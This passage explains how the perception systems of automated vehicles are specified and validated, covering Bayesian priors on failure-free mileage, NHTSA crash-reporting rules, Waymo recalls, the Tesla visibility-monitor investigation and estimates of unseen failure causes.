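A team can test how well experts judge their own uncertainty by asking them questions whose answers it already knows. If an expert gives 20 ranges and is 90% sure of each, about 18 should contain the true figure. If only 12 do, the expert is overconfident, and the team should widen that expert's other ranges or give them less weight.

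Such a test needs questions with known answers, and these are usually about common events. An engineer may be good at estimating how many pedestrians wear dark clothing in winter but have no basis for judging whether a detector misses one pedestrian in a million or one in ten million.

The German study of city accidents comes closest to checking expert judgement against real accidents. Nearly all the accidents involved a factor on the experts' list, but the study did not test any probabilities. Expert judgement therefore has better support as a way to decide what to test than as a source of error rates.

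### Adding earlier evidence to failure-free driving

Bayesian methods combine a developer's belief before a test, called the prior, with the test results. PROSPECT used this approach with simulations and track tests. In one cyclist scenario, a single successful track test, counted twice, raised the estimated chance of avoiding a collision from 65% to 67%.

The prototype avoided a collision in all 44 track tests that the team used. By the exact formula, this result alone would put an upper limit of 6.6% on the failure rate in similar conditions. But none of the tests matched the scenario in which something hides a crossing pedestrian from view, so they give no information about the failure rate there. The system did worst in this scenario in the simulations, where a braking-only version avoided just 22% of the crashes.

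The same approach can combine a prior with miles driven without a death. Suppose a developer describes its belief about the death rate *λ* by an exponential distribution with an average of 1/*b* deaths per mile. After *n* miles without a death, the belief is still an exponential distribution, but with an average of 1/(*b* + *n*). The upper 95% limit is then:

λ = 3 / (b + n)

This is the rule of three with *b* extra miles, so the prior has the same effect as having already driven *b* miles without a death.

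| Miles credited to the prior | Miles driven without a death | Upper limit per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 million | 12 |
| 75 million | 25 million | 3 |
| 250 million | 25 million | 1.09 |

In the last row, the developer reaches the human rate after only 25 million miles, but the prior supplies ten-elevenths of the evidence. Before driving any of those miles, the developer has to justify an expected rate of 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, well below the human rate. Simulations, track tests and hazard analysis might support that expectation, but treating them as equivalent to 250 million miles is a matter of judgement. Writing the prior as a number of miles lets a reviewer easily see and challenge that judgement.

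A different prior shows that driving without a death is good evidence against a severe flaw but much weaker evidence against a moderate one. Suppose the developer is 90% sure that a car causes 0.1 deaths per 100 million miles, but sees a 10% chance that a hidden flaw makes the rate higher. If the flaw would raise the rate to 10, driving 25 million miles without a death reduces the chance of the flaw from 10% to 0.9%. If it would raise the rate to only 2, still almost twice the human rate, the chance falls only to 6.5%.

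All of this assumes that the software and the driving conditions stay the same. If the developer retrains the detector or takes the cars into a new city, the earlier miles count in full only if the change did not affect the risk. The predicted rate could be checked against the accidents the same fleet later has, but for deaths this would take hundreds of millions of miles, and the prior was meant to avoid the need for that much driving.

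### Runway vision, with hardly any accidents to search

Accident records can reveal little about how a neural network fails to find a runway, because pilots have almost always had to spot the runway themselves. The runway detector described by Cappi and colleagues and Pai's system for recognising "No Entry" signs show what developers can do instead.

Cappi and colleagues derived requirements from the geometry of a landing, and Pai derived them from the severity of a missed sign. Neither started from an accident count, so a developer can write a specification even when accidents are few or absent, but still has to show that the system meets it.

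This is feasible for Pai's system. Showing that it meets the limit of one missed sign in 5,000 would take about 15,000 signs in a row without a miss. With two signs per flight, 50 aircraft making four flights a day could pass that many in about five weeks. The developer would have to include many different signs and conditions, because 15,000 approaches to a few signs at one airport would not be independent trials. Someone would also have to check whether the system had recognised each sign.

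The test is this short only because the system is a backup for the pilots. If the aircraft relied on the system and the limit were one miss in 10 million signs, the same 50 aircraft would need more than 200 years to complete it.

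## How do incidents after deployment change the specification?

Once a perception system is on the road, its developer can learn from the system's own failures as well as from human drivers' crashes. To correct the specification, someone has to report each failure and work out what the system perceived.

### From an incident to a new requirement

Suppose, as an invented example, that a car brakes late for a woman kneeling beside a van to change a wheel. The developer can use the incident in five steps:

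1. **Report the incident.** The driver complains, or the car uploads a recording because it braked hard.
2. **Find the perception cause.** Engineers replay the recording and see that the detector's confidence score for the woman stayed below its threshold until she was 15 m away.
3. **Name the broken operating assumption.** The requirement covered people who stand or walk, on the assumption that nobody kneels in the road.
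4. **Make the change.** The developer adds kneeling people to the requirement, collects images of them and retrains the detector.
5. **Retest.** The team runs the new detector on the recording, on images of other kneeling people and on all the earlier tests, because retraining can introduce new errors.

If the requirement still covers only people who stand or walk, nobody will test later versions of the detector on kneeling people. One of those versions could start missing them again, even if the team has added the recording to the training images, retrained, and confirmed that the detector now finds the woman.

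Retraining is not always the right change either:

| What the engineers find | What they change |
|---|---|
| The requirement left out kneeling people | The requirement |
| The requirement covered them, but few training images showed them | The data |
| The detector misses them despite plenty of images | The model or the sensors |
| No available sensor finds them in time at this speed | The operational design domain (ODD), for example with a lower speed limit |
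| The driver could have braked but did not know that the camera was struggling | The warning |

### What companies must report in the United States

NHTSA has required crash reports from companies since 2021. The current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and requires named manufacturers and operators to file these reports until April 2028. It covers level 2 driver assistance as well as automated driving systems, which can do all of the driving in at least some conditions.

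A crash counts if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it, or if the driver tried to turn the system on in that time. A company therefore cannot leave out a crash because the software handed control back just before the impact. What the company must report then depends on the outcome:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, hospital treatment, an airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user struck | Within five days | Within five days |
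| A vehicle towed away | Within five days | No report for this alone |
| Damage above $1,000 | In the following month | No report for this alone |
| Damage up to $1,000, where the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle | In the following month | No report for this alone |
| Damage up to $1,000, where another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

The five-day reporting deadline starts when the company hears about the crash, even if the source is a news story or an unverified complaint. A company that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day.

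The $1,000 threshold was new in 2025. Under the earlier version, companies had to report a crash of an automated car if it involved any injury or property damage, according to Buchalter's *NHTSAs Reporting Requirements re ADAS ADS Technologies* (2023), a law firm's summary. The 2025 amendment also ended most duplicate reports of the same crash and the monthly reports from companies with nothing to add. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* describes the aim as keeping the safety benefits while reducing unnecessary burdens.

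Removing duplicate reports loses little information, but the change in the last row of the table makes the data less useful for studying perception, because companies can now leave out many of the minor rear-end collisions that phantom braking causes. The order has never covered near misses, because it defines a crash as a physical impact.

### What the reports show about perception

NHTSA publishes the reports as data files, but companies can ask it to keep three fields confidential:

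- the version of the automation software
- whether the car was within its ODD
- the narrative of what happened.

NHTSA's chief counsel decides whether each claim is justified, and the field stays hidden until then. NHTSA considers the rest of the form to be the kind of information that is already public in police records.

The narrative, ODD and version fields are also the ones a perception developer at another company would most want to read. The narrative is where a company would explain, for example, that the detector mistook a lorry for a bridge. The ODD field would show whether people used the system in conditions it excluded, and the version would show whether the failure came before or after an update. When all three are hidden, the public record resembles an ordinary accident form that lists the place, the road surface and what the car hit.

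The number of reports is also a poor measure of how safe a system is. Companies do not have to state how many cars they have or how far those cars drive, so NHTSA publishes no crash rates. Automated cars usually record crashes in detail and send the data quickly. Many level 2 cars belong to private owners and record much less, so the manufacturer may never hear about a crash. NHTSA warns that a company with better data links may report more crashes for that reason alone, and that several reports may describe one crash. A higher count therefore does not by itself show that a company's detectors are worse.

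Even so, NHTSA's own staff can see the hidden fields and ask for more, and the reports have started investigations.

### Waymo's collisions with gates and chains

In May 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Waymo's driverless cars, partly because they had hit stationary or nearly stationary objects such as gates and chains. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), the form on which companies notify NHTSA of a recall, gives the sequence:

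| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2022 to April 2024 | Seven collisions with gates or chains that NHTSA later lists |
| 13 May 2024 | NHTSA opens its investigation |
| 7 November 2024 | Waymo releases new software |
| 11 December 2024 | Last of nine further collisions |
| 26 December 2024 | The whole fleet has the new software |
| 1 May 2025 | Waymo's safety board decides on a recall |

Nobody was hurt in the 16 collisions. The recall covered 1,212 driving systems. All of them already had the new software, so the recall recorded a completed repair and no car had to go to a workshop. Waymo says it had identified the problem and begun work on it before NHTSA's investigation started.

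Waymo changed the software and not the operating conditions, but its report leaves unclear whether the perception model changed. Waymo attributes the collisions to how the system detected the barrier or how it responded to the detection, and left the form's cause field blank. Either explanation is plausible. A chain across a car park entrance is thin, so it covers few pixels and returns little lidar signal. A gate is easier to detect, but the software might predict that it will open. Both failures could stem from an operating assumption that a lane on the map is open unless something solid stands in it, although Waymo names no assumption. Another developer could derive a test case from this report but not a requirement. The NTSB's second-by-second timeline of the Tempe crash was much more useful for deriving requirements.

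Waymo also gives no figure for its statement that the new software "significantly reduced the likelihood" of such collisions. The 16 collisions occurred about seven weeks apart on average. If the fleet stayed the same size and the old rate is taken as known, then by the rule of three Waymo would need about five months without a collision to show with 95% confidence that the rate had fallen at all, and about four years without one to show that it had fallen by 90%. A growing fleet would need less time, but tests with staged barriers are a more practical way to check the repair for a problem this rare.

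### Recalls that changed something else

Waymo responded in different ways in three later recalls. In the flooding case, a car on a faster road might slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane that it might be unable to cross, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The perception system had detected the water, so the failure was in the car's response. As an interim remedy, Waymo tightened its weather limits and updated its maps for all affected cars by 20 April 2026 (NHTSA, 2026). The permanent remedy was still in development. The interim remedy changed the operating conditions, which Waymo could do quickly because a company that runs its own taxis can keep them off the road in heavy rain while engineers work on the software.

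Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) lists 12 citations between September and November 2025 for how its cars behaved around stopped school buses, but no collisions. Waymo updated the software between 5 and 17 November and decided on the recall in December, after comparing the problem with how often human drivers pass school buses improperly. The crash reporting order would not have captured any of the 12 events, because none involved a collision.

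In July 2026, Waymo recalled software that could drive at speed into motorway construction zones. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to failing to recognise the zone, wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards, or both. As with the gates, the wording leaves open whether perception was at fault. A recognition failure would call for more training images of cones and barriers, whereas wrong prioritisation would call for a change to the planning software.

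### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" is a level 2 system that relies only on cameras. When Tesla stopped using radar in 2021, it added a run-time monitor that is supposed to warn the driver when visibility is poor. NHTSA is now investigating that monitor.

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using the system was involved in a fatal crash in reduced visibility. Tesla reported the crash to NHTSA on 27 June 2024 and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. NHTSA does not explain the seven months between the crash and the report. It opened its investigation in October 2024, based on four crash reports, including this one.

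By March 2026, the investigation covered nine crashes, with one death and one injury. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the monitor had not detected common conditions such as glare and airborne dust, or had warned the driver only immediately before impact. NHTSA also found other crashes in Tesla's answers, in each of which the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The fault therefore involved both the detector, which missed the vehicle, and the monitor, which did not detect that the detector was performing poorly.

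Tesla's analysis found that the updated monitor might have made a difference in only three of the nine crashes. NHTSA had doubts about the updated version too. It moved the case to an engineering analysis, the stage that can lead to a recall. It also extended the case to about 3.2 million vehicles and added six recent incidents to examine.

NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter sent to Tesla in July, asks for much of what a specification should contain. Tesla had to state:

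- how far away the system can detect and classify objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare
- which visibility problems the monitor cannot recognise
- how many training and test images show fog, glare or dust
- how often the monitor is right and wrong, and at what threshold
- how long it takes to alert the driver.

In the letter, NHTSA also asked Tesla how far its cars had driven in each mode every month since July 2024, because NHTSA does not collect this exposure data under the crash reporting order. It asked whether Tesla intended to file a recall for any of its changes, so the remedy was still undecided at that point. Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026.

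The known changes affect the monitor, the image processing and the warning. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had installed the monitor update or in which cars. Tesla has said it developed a way of reading the camera sensor directly that removes the effect of glare. In 2024, Tesla also changed the alert for degraded performance from red to yellow and removed its chime. NHTSA has asked for the reason, which may be a good one, such as too many false alarms. On its face, though, the change makes the warning easier to miss, and the system is already suspected of warning too late.

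Nothing in NHTSA's documents suggests that Tesla excluded fog or glare from the system's operating conditions. In its letter, NHTSA quotes a post in which Tesla claimed that the system "can drive in whiteout conditions", and asks whether this is accurate. Excluding such conditions would require a monitor that reliably recognises bad visibility, which is the capability NHTSA is investigating.

### Reporting rules outside the United States

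On 24 June 2026, the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must have an audited safety management system for the whole life of the vehicle and a safety case showing that it poses no unreasonable risk. UN News (2026) adds that they must continuously monitor and report performance so that authorities can assess the vehicles in real traffic. A report of the forum's March session, published by GlobalAutoRegs, says the drafts rely more on these elements than on pass-or-fail tests. If a manufacturer monitors its vehicles badly, an authority may therefore have little other evidence that the specification was wrong.

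The UN regulation is not yet binding. The Secretary-General received the draft on 28 July 2026, and it counts as adopted only after a six-month period for objections (United Nations, 2026), which cannot end before late January 2027. An older UN rule, Regulation No. 157 on automated lane keeping, already requires manufacturers to report critical incidents to the authority that approved the system.

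Since 2022, the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, have required manufacturers to monitor their vehicles in use, report safety-critical events and report regularly on performance. In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and publish its findings every year. It also provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to find causes rather than assign blame, as aviation accident investigators do. As of 2025, the government planned to have the full scheme working in the second half of 2027.

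For perception, the main advantage of the UN and EU approach is that reports can cover critical events that don't end in a collision. Its value will depend on how authorities define a critical event and whether the car records it.

### When an update makes old records out of date

Suppose a fleet drives 10 million km a month, its developer updates the software every two months, and the limit is one dangerous failure in 50 million km. By the rule of three, the fleet would have to drive 150 million km without such a failure to show that it meets the limit, which would take 15 months. The developer would have updated the software seven times by then. No version would have driven more than 20 million km, so strictly, the evidence for any one version would never be complete.

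One reply is that an old incident describes the surroundings as well as the software, and chains still hang across entrances after an update.

Comparing the old and new versions on the same recordings can also show how much of the record still applies. Tesla's finding on the nine crashes is a small example, since it suggests that most of those crashes are still relevant to the updated cars. If a developer with a large store of recordings found that the new detector gave the same output as the old one in 98% of encounters, the old distance would be reasonable evidence about those encounters, and the team could concentrate its tests on the other 2%. But this 2% might contain most of the dangerous failures, so the developer cannot simply credit the new version with 98% of the old kilometres. Replay also shows only what the old car saw, and a new version that slowed down earlier would have had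 a different view.

All of this requires knowing which version each car was running. In its letter, NHTSA asks for the version in every crash and whether particular updates were on the car. People outside NHTSA may not be able to sort the crashes by version, because it is one of the three fields that companies can ask to keep confidential.

### Unreported failures

Fixing every reported failure may remove very little of the danger. The hypothetical comparison below describes two fleets that have the same number of incidents for different reasons.

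| | Many rare causes | A few common causes |
|---|---|---|
| Number of causes | 1,000 | 10 |
| How often each leads to an incident | Once in 100 million km | Once in 1 million km |
| Incidents in the first 10 million km | 100 | 100 |
| Causes that appear at least once | 95 | 10 |
| Incidents in the next 10 million km, after perfect repairs | About 90 | Almost none |

In the fleet with many rare causes, the developer investigates 100 incidents and repairs all 95 causes without introducing any new errors, yet the incident rate falls by less than 10%. A list of closed cases would look equally impressive for both fleets.

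The developer can tell the fleets apart by counting repeats. I. J. Good published a simple estimate in 1953, building on an idea of Alan Turing's. It divides the number of causes seen exactly once by the total number of incidents, which gives roughly the chance that the next incident will have a new cause. The estimate is about 90% for the fleet with rare causes and almost zero for the other, which matches the table. A developer who wants to claim that repairs have made the fleet safer should publish this figure alongside the number of repairs.

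The estimate depends on what counts as one cause. Waymo's 16 collisions are 16 repeats if "gate-like barrier" is a single cause, but the software may fail on a chain, a swing gate and a rising bar for different reasons. The best reply to the objection is that a good repair covers more than the case that prompted it. If Waymo's new software handles barriers in general, it also prevents collisions with kinds of barrier that no Waymo car has hit yet. The company could test this by staging encounters with barriers that were not in the 16 collisions or the training data.

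Counting repeats also cannot correct for incidents that never reach the developer. NHTSA's first list of Waymo collisions contained seven and covered the period up to 25 April 2024, but Waymo later added nine more, the earliest of which happened on 28 February. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. When reporting is incomplete, the number of reports could fall because the cars are safer or because the developer is recording a smaller share of incidents.

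A developer can reduce this problem by looking for failures without waiting for a report. They can search recordings for moments when two sensors disagreed or the driver suddenly took over. They can also have people check a random sample of ordinary driving for pedestrians the detector missed. The random sample gives a fair estimate of the miss rate, including misses that caused no incident, but rare failures require a large sample. If the detector misses one pedestrian in 100,000, people would have to check about 300,000 encounters to have a 95% chance of finding at least one miss.
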